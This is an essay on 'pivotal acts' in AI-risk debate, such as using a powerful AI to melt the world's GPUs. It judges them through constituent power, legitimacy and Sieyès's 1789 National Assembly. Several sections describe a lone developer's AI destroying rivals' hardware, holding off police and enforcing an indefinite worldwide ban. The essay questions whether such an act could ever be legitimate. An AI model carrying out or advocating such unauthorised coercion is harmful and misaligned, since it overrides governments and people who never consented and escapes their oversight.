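# Pivotal acts as constituent power and law-founding violence

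## What a pivotal act is, and the constitutional terms for judging it

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long argued that an AI far more capable than people would kill them by default. In the usual scenario, one developer builds a powerful system first, keeps control of it, and uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The standard example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI.

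The act would bind everyone, including governments, though nobody would have authorised the developer to do it. Political and legal theorists have an old vocabulary for this kind of power, developed mostly in arguments about revolutions and emergencies. It distinguishes whether an act is worth doing from whether the person doing it has any right to command.

### The definition and its history

Arbital's *Pivotal act* page defines the term as covering actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Yudkowsky.) The page calls this a guarded term, meaning one that people should take care not to stretch. Otherwise, someone with an AI safety grant might choose to write about legal liability for factory accidents, because they know they can finish that work, and then argue that the paper indirectly helps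 humanity survive.

The page sets a high bar for calling an act pivotal. It compares AI development to dealing through a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, some red (good) and some black (fatal). A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is merely welcome. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either. Copying fifty researchers into computers and running them at 10,000 times human speed would be, because although they would still have to solve the problem, they could do so without racing anyone.

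"Pivotal" once described any event that settled the long-run future, including an AI killing everyone. Researchers found that they had no precise term for the good events, and in late 2021 usage shifted. "Pivotal act" came to mean only a good event, and the bad ones were called "existential catastrophes".

This change was sensible for people discussing strategy, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to judge such an act. Under the older usage one could ask whether a pivotal event was good or bad, whereas the newer usage builds a good outcome into the definition, so an act that turned out badly was never pivotal. The word "cure" works the same way, in that a surgeon who promises to perform a cure tomorrow is stating a hope, and the patient still wants to know the odds. Likewise, a developer who announces a pivotal act has assumed the good outcome that a court, a parliament or a frightened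 neighbouring state would want the developer to establish. The developer could not establish it in time, because the test is set a billion years out, so when the decision is made the act can only be called an attempt.

The examples on the page raise some of the same difficulty. One potential pivotal act is to use a limited AI to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case" only temporarily and with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". The page leaves open who would have to find the damage acceptable. A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies would be the largest constitutional event in history, but it is only a borderline case on a list sorted by effect on survival. The card game also includes a joker that permanently prevents any ace from turning up, which Arbital counts as hugely significant but "not necessarily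 good". So even a permanent and successful ban on advanced AI would not automatically be pivotal, because somebody would still have to show that it was worth having.

Everyday usage is looser. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer for general readers, describes a pivotal act as typically meaning a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that is meant to significantly reduce existential risk. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, objected that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delays AI by a few years or decades. A delay could still meet the strict definition if someone had a working plan for the time it bought. The looser definition has an advantage for judging these acts because it depends on the actor's aim. That aim already exists when the actor decides, and the definition still covers acts that fail.

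### The acute risk period

The case for performing such an act rests on the acute risk period, the time when some actor could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. In a fundraising document, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good outcome. People do not yet know what the best long-run future looks like, and anyone who rushes to fix one in place will probably make catastrophic mistakes. They therefore need a stable period to work it out, and they cannot have one while any of several projects might end the world, so ending the acute risk period comes first. MIRI expected this to take new technology, which a deliberately limited AI could help to develop by automating a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The builder might be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration.

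The argument for a lone actor rests on the speed and number of rivals, not on any logical requirement in this chain. Yudkowsky has guessed that, at best, only a very few actors would have dangerous AI for between three months and two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would increase its capability too far. Stopping a single competitor achieves little if another arrives six months later. He also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, in a passage that Critch (2022) quotes and agrees with in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Preventing every other project in the world from succeeding takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power would not be too weak to be dangerous.

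Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, starts from the same premise but thinks that if the act takes that much power, no single institution should plan to wield it. He argues that a laboratory planning to burn other people's chips would frighten its rivals into hurrying, and would need staff willing to violate property laws and state boundaries. He instead proposes a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each bring about part of the change. His example was a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that would physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments about the "global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, and about the violence that would be used against countries that refused to have their computers monitored.

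The objection is fair, since sharing the work among many institutions does not produce the consent of those who refuse. But it hardly helps the lone developer, who faces the same refusals and has consulted nobody.

MIRI said it would trust the task to a project with strong security, closed research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, sufficient resources, and a heavy emphasis on alignment, the work of making an AI reliably do what its builders intend. These are all qualities of the project itself, and the list does not include a mandate from anyone outside it. The institute has since changed course. Its leading answer became worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AI (MIRI 2024), and its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours an internationally coordinated halt. But the argument for acting alone remains, because it grows stronger each time governments fail to agree.

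### Constituent power, sovereignty and the right to rule

The legal theorist Martin Loughlin (2017), in *On Constituent Power*, traces the distinction between constituted and constituent power to disputes about kings in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Calvinist jurists of that period separated the personal sovereignty of the ruler from the real sovereignty of the people who had authorised him. Constituted power belongs to any office or institution whose authority comes from a constitution. For example, a traffic warden may fine a driver because a statute empowers her to, and the legislature could pass the statute because the constitution empowered it. Constituent power is the power to make a constitution, and theorists hold that it does not derive from any existing law. Similarly, people who meet to start a chess club adopt its rules without any club rule permitting them to.

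Since the American and French revolutions, the standard view has been that constituent power belongs to the people, but a ruler can easily claim it for himself. Napoleon declared in 1804 that he was the constituent power, and Loughlin remarks that many authoritarian rulers have shared this conviction, if only implicitly.

*The Constitutional Dimension of AI* (Simoncini, 2026) repeats the classical definition of sovereignty as power that recognises no superior, which means that nobody can appeal against the sovereign's decisions. A state of exception is a condition in which the authorities set ordinary law aside to meet an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt joined the two ideas by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Schmitt became a Nazi, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt* cites critics who find continuity between his legal theory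 and fascist ideology. The entry also notes his influence on present-day calls for executive power free of legal restraint.

Three more terms concern the standing of an act or an actor.

- Legality is conformity with the law in force. A driver who has paid the meter has parked legally.
- Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule or the goodness of the results. A stranger who walks into a classroom and teaches algebra brilliantly has no standing to expel a pupil.
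- Justification is the case for an act from its purpose or results, and it may hold even where the actor has no right to rule. A passer-by who smashes a car window to free a child on a hot day has done well, and may not then drive the car away.

A pivotal act closely resembles the car window case. Suppose a developer stops every rival project, and everyone would otherwise have died. Preventing those deaths is about as strong a justification as an act can have, but it does not follow that the developer may decide what happens next or that anyone owes it obedience. Arbital defines a pivotal act only by its results, so even a successful one would have a justification, but its legitimacy would still be unsettled.

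Lawyers cannot settle the matter by reading the law more closely, either. In the legal positivist Hans Kelsen's theory, each legal norm owes its validity to a higher norm, up to a founding norm that legal science can only presuppose. Kelsen treats the question of who authorised the original constitution as political. Loughlin finds this too narrow, arguing that the practice of legality depends on political conditions that it cannot itself guarantee. Theorists also disagree about whether constituent power lasts. LSE's page on Martin Loughlin, in connection with one of his books, describes two possibilities. A people may exhaust the power in the single act of making a constitution, or it may keep the power in reserve as a source of authority in a crisis. The second view would be far more useful for defending a pivotal act as an exercise of constituent power, but the defender would still have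 to identify the people who hold that power.

### Which order the act would break

Past revolutionaries usually sought to replace the constitution of a particular country. A pivotal act has no such target, because there is no world constitution to suspend or replace. Nearly two hundred states have their own legal systems, and international law treats these states as formally equal and entitles none of them to legislate for the rest.

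If a developer in one country disabled AI hardware in all the others, it would destroy property wherever the hardware stood and commit a serious crime in most of those places. If its own government ordered the operation, that government would intrude on the territory of every other state and very likely violate the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force. If its government knew nothing, the developer would break the law at home as well. The act would violate all these legal orders at once without expressly replacing any of them, and parliaments and courts would continue to work as before.

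It is hard to see what an act described that way founds, but the classical formula, that a sovereign has no superior, suggests that it founds something. If a country's law allows its citizens to build a certain kind of AI and an outside party can reliably prevent them, the country has acquired a superior on that subject, even if its constitution is unchanged. Much depends on whether the developer stays, because one who does damage and then leaves has not become the country's superior.

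A developer that claims to act for humanity faces a further difficulty. Rousseau noticed that a people cannot meet and agree on its own founding, because only the founding makes it a people. As he put it, in a line Loughlin quotes, "the effect would have to become the cause". A shared language or older institutions can often make this less of a problem for a nation. Humanity has no electorate, and no assembly with authority to speak for it, so no body could approve or refuse an act that a developer said was for everyone.

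This leaves two questions. Does a pivotal act suspend the existing legal orders, which then resume, or does it found a new authority above them? And if nobody could have authorised the act beforehand, what could make it legitimate afterwards? The main candidate is ratification, meaning later approval by the people the act binds, but it is far from clear who would give that approval or whether they would be free to refuse.

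Very little writing addresses either question directly. The AI side of the debate consists mostly of forum posts, such as those under LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* tag, which include a 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo on how hard alignment is. Academic and policy work covers related subjects. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) proposes six tests, including legitimacy and non-domination, for an authority far more capable than the people it governs, but does not discuss the act that would establish such an authority. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* discusses a small group's seizure of power as a danger to prevent. The closest work is probably Naked Punch's *AI and Constitutive Power*, an essay that applies Walter Benjamin's idea of lawmaving violence to the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In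 that case, the company founds an order over a machine without changing other people's legal orders.

Neither the Arbital page nor Critch's post uses the term "constituent power". Benjamin, Schmitt and Hannah Arendt (who distinguished justification from legitimacy) all died before anyone proposed a pivotal act. Calling such an act a founding or a dictatorship applies their theories to a case they never considered, so whoever does this has to argue that the theories fit.

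## Burning all the GPUs: the standard example and what would follow it

Ngo and Yudkowsky held the dialogue on Discord in September 2021, and MIRI later published the logs. Yudkowsky had in mind a particular action for the first developers to take with their AI, but he did not name it. He instead gave the example of having the AI build machines that seek out the world's GPUs, melt them, and do nothing else.

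He openly explained why he chose this example. Machines that move through the whole world and pick out one kind of object would be very hard to make safe, so a sensible developer would do something easier. He can therefore tell anyone who is outraged that he does not plan to burn the GPUs. The example still conveys roughly how powerful the AI would have to be and how far his real proposal lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that can get a hearing in politics.

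Yudkowsky used the example again in 2022, in a long list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He called it "a mild overestimate" of the power required. If it were not an overestimate, he added, burning the GPUs would be the smallest act that works, and he could no longer deny advocating it. So he disowns the method but stands by the approximate scale of the force. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, by asking how each would help with an AI strong enough to shut down every GPU in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test.

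Yudkowsky agrees with objections to the details of the machines, so they miss the point. The question of who would permit such an act is a more serious objection, because he expects the act he really has in mind to be unacceptable too.

### What the actor does the next day

People in these discussions have imagined at least three things the actor might do after melting the GPUs, and the political character of the act depends on which one the actor chooses.

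In one-off destruction, the actor destroys the hardware once and then withdraws. The appeal of this version is that an actor who withdraws isn't giving anybody orders. But in an online discussion in late 2021, a participant told Yudkowsky that he expected the nearest authority to arrest the team at once, confiscate its AI and put it to other uses. Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things as well, or credibly threaten to. That may well be true, but an actor that holds off the police with such threats has not withdrawn. To withdraw safely, it would have to disable its own AI first, and then it could not act again.

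Yudkowsky did not see how anyone would realistically reach this position. He expected that no owner of a large AI laboratory, and no government with one on its territory, would knowingly go along. At most, he could picture Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a closed team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The other participant doubted that Singapore would be enough protection. Singapore would have just destroyed a great deal of other countries' property, and several larger governments would want to seize the AI and the people who ran it.

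Under a standing prohibition, the actor continues to monitor and prevent AI development. Yudkowsky's own standard seems to require this. When someone suggested destroying every chip factory in the world, he replied that he would not call this pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories and be back in the same position. Melting the GPU farms would count if the machines also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend development "indefinitely pending an unlock".

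Somebody must have the power to lift the ban, and somebody must decide from the start what it covers. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and that chip designers would study how the machines identified their targets and disguise new hardware to evade them. The reply was that the actor could take further steps to keep its advantage. In practice, somebody would have to revise the list of forbidden equipment and decide whether to hear objections, such as those from a hospital whose scanner is on the list. Regulators make such decisions every day, but they do so under statutes that a legislature can amend.

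The third version is accelerated research, in which the actor uses its AI to gain a large research lead and intervenes only locally. Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested an example in reply to Critch. The AI would help make thousands of fast-running digital copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI progress elsewhere and "locally intervene before anything dangerous happens". He preferred this to the mass destruction of property. In this version, the actor would spend the next day mostly on research.

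### How often the actor would have to strike

Suppose that research on safe AI takes 30 years and that the industry can rebuild its hardware in 5. Both figures are illustrative, though Yudkowsky warned in 2023 that studying AI safety effectively could take decades, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. The effect of the first strike then lasts until year 5. To cover all 30 years, the actor must strike six times, in years 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

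The number of strikes needed is the research time divided by the rebuilding time, rounded up. If rebuilding takes 10 years, three strikes are enough. A single strike is enough only if rebuilding takes at least as long as the research.

One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that a 10-year delay should count as pivotal for anyone who expects disaster within six months to two years, since it gives them five to twenty times as long. The multiplication is correct, but the delay should be compared with the time the work requires, not with the old deadline. A student who has one hour left for an essay that needs thirty is much better off with ten, but still cannot finish.

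The sum may even make the one-off version look better than it is, because it assumes that people rebuild in the same way each time. After the first strike they would presumably hide or scatter the new hardware, and better algorithms might reduce how much they need, so the later intervals would be shorter.

Perhaps nobody would rebuild, because investors who expected a second strike would refuse to pay for the factory. One strike would then be enough for the ban to hold for thirty years, but it would hold because everyone believed the actor would strike again. Most law works this way, and most people pay their taxes without ever meeting a bailiff.

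Either way, the actor needs an organisation that lasts, since a founder who is 45 at the first strike would be 70 at the last. Throughout, somebody must guard the AI, recruit staff, choose who will order the next strike and judge when the research is finished. The research presumably needs computers, so the actor must also decide whose to spare. If it spares only its own, it has a monopoly on the technology it took from everybody else. A group that enforces a rule on every country for a generation and answers to none of them meets the classical description of a sovereign, at least on that subject. Yudkowsky does not describe his example in those terms.

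Some of his readers came close to it, though. A commenter on the first of Critch's two posts wrote that he had never understood what the team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. Every government would treat it as an enemy, so it would have to be able to defeat their armed forces. Then, to keep society from collapsing, it would probably have to "become the government yourself", or else persuade existing governments to cooperate. Another reader agreed that melting the GPUs would not be enough without a way to stop new ones being made. He tentatively suggested machines that would keep destroying GPUs indefinitely and would be very hard to get rid of.

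This last idea would let the actor leave while the ban stayed in force, so in a sense nobody would be ruling. I doubt that the people living under the ban would find this much better than a dictator, who can at least change his mind. If the machines misclassified a new medical device as a GPU, people would have no one to ask for an exception.

Yudkowsky's public proposal is just as long-lasting, but he asks governments to carry it out. His 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all. Because the ban would be indefinite and might have an exemption, somebody would have to keep administering it.

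### Whether accelerated research escapes the sum

Accelerated research reduces the other number in the calculation, the time the research takes. If the copied researchers run at 10,000 times human speed, as in the example on Arbital's page, they get through 30 years of thought in about 26 hours. At a hundred times human speed, they need less than four months. Rivals could not rebuild much in that time, so the actor would strike once at most, and perhaps not at all. These figures hold only for work that consists of thinking, because laboratory experiments would still take as long as they do now.

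Ngo had raised a version of this in the 2021 debate, when he suggested that the pivotal act could be an AI making progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than melting GPUs. An AI that designs machines has to be good at engineering, but one that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he would rather not have an untrustworthy system think about either. Ngo replied that solving intellectual problems is different from achieving things in the world, and that an AI trained to answer questions or prove theorems might become far better than people at those tasks without acquiring goals of its own.

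Yudkowsky granted some of this. He thought a safe theorem-prover would plausibly be much easier to build, and said he would switch to that plan immediately if anyone could name a theorem whose proof would save the world. Nobody could, which fitted his view that there are no weak pivotal acts. If a rock could save the world, he said, "I can build you a very safe rock". In a later discussion with Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research for a newsletter, Yudkowsky compared the request for a safe AI that does alignment research to a request for "nonwet water". Shah was more hopeful. He thought there was a real chance that partial precautions, such as an AI that only proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out, would work up to the level of ability that a pivotal act requires.

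Suppose Shah and Ngo are right and the research succeeds. The actor now knows how to build a safe AI, but nobody else has to use its design, and a rival can still build a cheaper, more dangerous one. If the actor published its results and everyone willingly adopted them, it would have ended the danger without ruling anyone. Otherwise, it has to stop those who refuse.

Bensinger's example includes local interventions for this purpose. They would do far less damage than burning every chip, which counts heavily in their favour. But the actor would still be watching laboratories in countries that never agreed to it, and closing those it judged dangerous. It would have this power however rarely it used it. Accelerated research therefore avoids the repetition, but it avoids ruling the others only if they come along willingly. It also relies more than the other versions on the AI being trustworthy,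 which is why Yudkowsky would do something else first.

### Critch's case against planning to act alone

Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) deals with an earlier stage, the years in which a laboratory is planning to shut down its rivals by force. He counts as force any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking, mass propaganda and threats as well as physical sabotage, even if nobody is hurt. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that AI laboratories should shut down their rivals by force.

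Critch argued that the staff such a laboratory needs cause trouble long before any attack. Other institutions notice their hostility and stop cooperating. As the team grows, its members begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan, and recruits who disagree with it make the suspicion worse. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop it. Meanwhile, people change jobs and the plan leaks, so staff at rival laboratories fear even for their physical safety and race harder. In his account, a plan meant to buy time for careful work starts to reduce that time years before anyone acts.

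One reader doubted that the effect was large, since laboratories already had more than enough reasons to race. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed as a compromise that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but a well-meaning developer who happens to be able to perform one should do so. He thought this norm need not speed up the race, since good people would be equally happy for any other good person to succeed. He admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simple terms. Rival governments are also unlikely to agree on who is good or bad, and a norm that applies to whichever laboratory is ahead gives everyone else a reason to fear that laboratory.

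Critch also attacked the reasoning behind the plan. In his reconstruction, the argument has two premises: AI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build a safe AI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. It concludes that the first group should develop the means to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepted both premises with one amendment, replacing "the group allows" with "the world allows". The amendment matters because the original wording already gives the first group the job of deciding what everyone else may do, whereas under the new wording somebody else might stop the other projects. Critch suggested that a laboratory could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders well before it had an AI able to shut down its rivals, and that these outsiders could then help to regulate the technology.

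He wanted humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as an AI loose on the internet or an irresponsible nation building one unsafely, but he objected to AI developers being the ones who plan to build them. Similarly, most people want the fire brigade to be able to break down doors, but would object if a shopkeeper decided on his own to break down the doors of other shops.

The obvious reply is that there may be no public authority willing to do the job. One commenter observed that people who favour pivotal acts imagine a world in which most organisations do not care about the danger, so it does no good to assign the job to the United Nations. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, brought up gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had not banned it, despite frightening results and plenty of regulatory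 proposals. AI would be harder still to ban, because people understand plagues and there is much less money in them. Bensinger added that "safer" can mean doing less harm oneself or leaving the world in less danger. When American regulators held back Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of tests did much more harm. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may likewise become less dangerous itself while leaving the world in more danger.

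Wentworth also argued that a lone actor has a far easier task than a coalition of governments. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the effects of intending it. Wentworth answered that, even allowing for how others would react, aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, but he gave no calculation. In a later review he conceded that he deserved to lose some credit because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI work, although they had not banned it.

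I think the reply is right that knowing who ought to have acted is not much use if nobody else will act in time. But it justifies the lone developer only if a forecast about governments is correct, and the developer would be making that forecast. A company has an obvious interest in concluding that every parliament will fail and that it must therefore take over their work. The case is hard because the forecast might still be right.

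### The "AI immune system" and the charge of dictatorship

Critch's example of a pivotal process, published two months after the first post, was an "AI immune system". Besides the network of emitters, it required the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, to become much more secure. He wrote that it would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all this on everyone. He expected a shared effort to be safer because it could proceed piecemeal, and easier because it would alarm fewer people. He did not claim that humanity would manage it, and he asked readers to set aside whether the system would be sufficient.

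Yudkowsky insisted on details. Besides his questions about dictatorship and violence, he asked what "way more secure" meant and who would control the weapons. He wrote that plans sound less frightening when they are vague, and that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening they are. The year before, he had similarly complained to Shah that someone with an abstract plan can imagine a powerful AI when asked whether the plan would work and a weak one when asked whether it is safe, without noticing the switch.

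Yudkowsky is right about enforcement, and Critch had already conceded most of the point by asking for the equipment. To make a ban work, its enforcers have to detect forbidden AI in every country and override owners who object. If one country stays outside the ban, people who want to build forbidden AI will go there. This is true whether one institution does the enforcing or twenty do.

The word "dictatorship" means more than enforcement, however. Every state coerces people, and the tax office will take the property of someone who refuses to pay. A dictatorship is a government whose subjects cannot restrain or remove the people giving the orders. Critch does not specify how his network would be governed, so it might or might not be one. Twenty states could run the emitters under published rules, with a court to hear complaints from countries that lost their computers and a right for each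 state to switch off the equipment on its own territory. If a single agency held the controls instead, Yudkowsky's description would fit. The milder version has a weakness, though, because a state could switch off its emitters while a rogue AI was running there.

None of this helps the lone developer, who has no partners able to withdraw and no court above it.

The question of authority did come up once, over the word "legitimate". Critch had originally written of "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and a commenter objected that the word combined several claims. Someone who calls a Covid test illegitimate might mean that it does not work or that the regulator has not approved it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and removed the word, referring instead to "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is clearer about who would enforce the rules, but the emitters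 are for use against people who have not consented.

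## The French National Assembly of 1789: Sieyès and the claim to act for a whole people

In June 1789 several hundred French deputies claimed to act for the whole nation, including the nobles and bishops who denied that they could. The clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès supplied their theory, which was the first modern statement of constituent power. Anyone defending a pivotal act as a founding will probably have to draw on his work, because he explains how people can make fundamental law that no existing law permits.

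### From January to July 1789

The Estates-General, an assembly of the kingdom that had last met in 1614, had three orders: the clergy, the nobility, and the Third Estate, which was everyone else. In the summer of 1788 the king's ministers agreed to summon it again because they needed money and could not get their reforms past the high courts. In September the most important of those courts, the Parlement of Paris, declared that the Estates-General must meet in its old form, with one vote for each order. The clergy and nobles could then together defeat the Third Estate on anything that affected their privileges.

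The finance minister, Jacques Necker, had invited writers to say how the assembly should be organised. Sieyès replied with *What Is the Third Estate?*, a 127-page pamphlet published anonymously in January 1789, according to Inventaire's *Qu'est-ce que le Tiers-État?*. By then the king had agreed that the Third Estate could have as many deputies as the other two orders combined, but he had not said whether deputies would vote by order or by head. The extra deputies would make no difference if votes were counted by order.

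The Estates-General opened at Versailles in May. Sieyès, though a priest, sat for the Third Estate of Paris. For five weeks the Third Estate's deputies refused to do business as a separate order. On 10 June they began to check the credentials of all the deputies and invited the other orders to take part, but only a few of the lower clergy came. On 17 June they voted to call themselves the National Assembly. The vote was 490 to 90, according to the notes in *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014), an English edition of his political writings. They also declared the existing taxes illegal but allowed their collection for as long as the Assembly sat, which gave the king a reason not to dissolve it.

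On 20 June the deputies found their hall locked. They moved to an indoor tennis court nearby and swore not to separate until the kingdom had a constitution, a promise now known as the Tennis Court Oath. Three days later the king declared their decrees void and ordered the three estates to meet separately. The deputies stayed in their seats, and on 27 June he gave way and told the remaining nobles and clergy to join them. On 9 July they took the name Constituent Assembly. Meanwhile, troops were gathering around Paris, and the king withdrew them only after a crowd stormed the Bastille on 14 July.

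### How a nation can act without a constitution

Sieyès starts from isolated individuals who wish to unite. He says this wish already makes them a nation, with all the rights of one. At first they settle their common business together. Later there are too many of them to meet, so they hand part of the work to delegates. The delegates hold this power in trust and cannot enlarge it themselves, just as an agent asked to let a house cannot decide to sell it.

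In this account a constitution is a set of instructions to the nation's delegates. It organises the government and limits what the government may do, but it cannot bind the nation, whose will is subject only to natural law. Nobody existed before the nation who could have imposed a constitution on it. The nation cannot bind itself either, because it would be both parties to the contract and could always release itself.

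In 1789 the orders disagreed about whether the Estates-General should vote by order or by head. To settle this by a vote, the Estates-General would first have had to decide how to count that vote, which was the question in dispute. Sieyès concluded that no constituted body can decide its own constitution, and that only the nation can do so.

Sieyès argued that since 25 million people cannot assemble, they must send extraordinary representatives. These may follow any procedure they like, because they stand in for a nation that is not bound by any procedure. But he limited their role in other ways. The nation would appoint them for a single purpose and a limited time, and he did not want them to sit in the legislature they had designed, in case they favoured a body they were about to join. He also outlined the elections, in which voters in France's 40,000 parishes would choose deputies by district,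 and the districts would form provinces that sent representatives to the capital.

Somebody would still have to call these elections, and no law specified who. Sieyès asked impatiently, "who has not such a right?" He thought that in an emergency, anyone able to call the nation together had a duty to do so. The king was especially well placed to do it, even though he had no authority to decide the constitution's contents.

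### Fewer than 200,000 against 25 million

Sieyès estimated the size of the privileged orders. He began with 40,000 parish priests, added curates, canons, monks, nuns and others, and arrived at 81,400 clergy. For the nobility, he started with Brittany, where he assumed there were 2,000 noble families of five people each. Brittany had about an eleventh of the French population, so he multiplied by eleven and got 110,000. He regarded this as a maximum, because Brittany had more nobles than other provinces. Together the two orders came to fewer than 200,000 people in a country of 25 or 26 million.

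The clergy and nobility together made up less than one in a hundred of the French population. If the Estates-General voted by order, they would have two of the three votes, and Sieyès said that defending this arrangement meant claiming that two and two make five. If it voted by head, they would still have half the votes.

He also used the count to answer the objection that the Third Estate, if it met alone, would have no mandate from the clergy or the nobility and so could not legislate for them. Sieyès replied that it had a mandate from everyone else and could deliberate for the nation "minus a trivial two hundred thousand heads". He then showed how to allow for the absentees. Each deputy of the Third Estate represented about 50,000 people, so the privileged orders would have been entitled to four deputies at most. If the Assembly required half its votes plus five to pass a measure, the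 absentees could not have changed any result, even by voting unanimously against it.

This arithmetic is a good answer to the charge that a few missing mandates made the Assembly powerless, but it works only because the other mandates existed. We can use it to decide how much weight to give each group's deputies once the groups have chosen them. Even then, the figure of 25 million overstates the Assembly's mandate. It includes women and children, and Sieyès himself would have given neither a vote, so most of the people he counted had no say in who acted for them.

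Sieyès also made a harsher argument that did not depend on numbers. He wrote that people who claim exemption from the common law have left the nation, and he compared the privileged orders to a malignant tumour. They could return by giving up their privileges. This argument is much more dangerous than the one from numbers, because a group that may decide who belongs to the people can always make the people unanimous by expelling those who disagree.

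### What the deputies lacked

In the pamphlet, Sieyès had said that the Third Estate could either meet alone as the National Assembly or suspend its power and ask the nation to elect extraordinary representatives. He called the second course the most straightforward and magnanimous, but in June the deputies took the first.

The king had summoned the assembly mainly to deal with his finances, and nobody had elected the deputies as a constituent assembly. Many voters had given them written grievances that asked for a constitution, but on Sieyès's own theory these requests were not enough to give them constituent power. His draft declaration of rights, presented on 21 July, had the deputies admit that the Assembly did not precisely meet the requirements for exercising that power. Under the draft, the constitution they wrote would bind the French provisionally, until a new body convened for the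 purpose had approved it.

The Assembly did not adopt this provision, and no such body ever approved the constitution. It took effect in 1791 with the king's acceptance and collapsed in August 1792, when an uprising in Paris overthrew him. The Assembly's founding act in the name of the people therefore never received the later approval that Sieyès had thought necessary.

### A power invented partly to replace sovereignty

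Sieyès's language about the nation can sound like a claim to absolute power. The historian Lucia Rubinelli thinks this misreads him. In her introduction to *Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021), she argues that he deliberately kept constituent power apart from sovereignty. To him, sovereignty meant an absolute power that its holder could abuse, whether that holder was a king, a parliament or the people. Constituent power has a narrower use, which is to create institutions that are limited because they did not create themselves and cannot alter their own mandate. (Carl Schmitt later merged the two ideas again, as Rubinelli (2020) argued in a lecture, and Hannah Arendt thought that a nation's will was too changeable to support a constitution.)

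The political theorist Peter Niesen accepts much of this in Verfassungsblog's *Extinguishing the Burning Embers* (2020). He agrees that representatives can exercise constituent power, but objects that in Rubinelli's account the people use it only once, to authorise the founding, and then have no further role. Sieyès's pamphlet supports Niesen's objection, since it says that a nation can never lose the right to change its constitution. The July draft also says that a people always has the right to reform its constitution. *Taming Sovereignty* describes jurists of France's Second Republic, founded in 1848, who held instead that constituent power should disappear once the people had approved a constitution.

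3:16 AM's *Lucia Rubinelli, Constituent Power*, a review of Rubinelli's book, raises the question of whether all the fine distinctions in this literature are useful. This distinction is useful for judging a pivotal act, because the founder does not keep the power on either Rubinelli's reading or Niesen's.

Sieyès later set stricter limits on the people's power. In 1795, after the Terror, he told the National Convention that unlimited powers were "a political monster and a great error of the French people". He thought the French had got rid of their king and then imagined the people's power on the model of the king's. In his view, people who form a political association pool only as much power as they need to enforce each person's rights and duties, so even the whole people has no unlimited power to hand over. He proposed a constitutional jury to judge alleged violations of the constitution,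 but the Convention unanimously rejected it.

Sieyès did not strictly follow his own theory. In 1799 he arranged a coup to bring in a new constitution of his own, and chose Napoleon to supply the troops. Napoleon then altered the constitution to suit himself.

### An actor that nobody elected

An AI developer considering a pivotal act could easily adopt the first half of Sieyès's argument. It could argue that governments disagree about who may stop dangerous AI, that existing institutions are parties to the disagreement, and that none of them can settle it without taking its own authority for granted. The developer might then conclude that legal forms no longer matter.

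Sieyès argued that the nation was free from legal forms, and that its representatives shared this freedom only because the nation had sent them. The second part of this argument doesn't extend to a developer. A developer has investors and customers, and perhaps a licence from its government, but none of these has appointed it to act for anyone else. The deputies' claim to act for the nation was also defective, though much less so, because they had exceeded their instructions but the nation had sent them.

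The deputies also needed taxpayers to keep paying, soldiers not to fire on them and, in July, Parisians to take their side. Any of these groups could have refused, so their cooperation was a rough test of whether the French would accept the Assembly, although it was not an election and fear or hunger explains some of it. A developer whose machines can melt the world's GPUs and hold off the police needs hardly anyone's cooperation, so its claim to act for humanity could prevail even if it were false.

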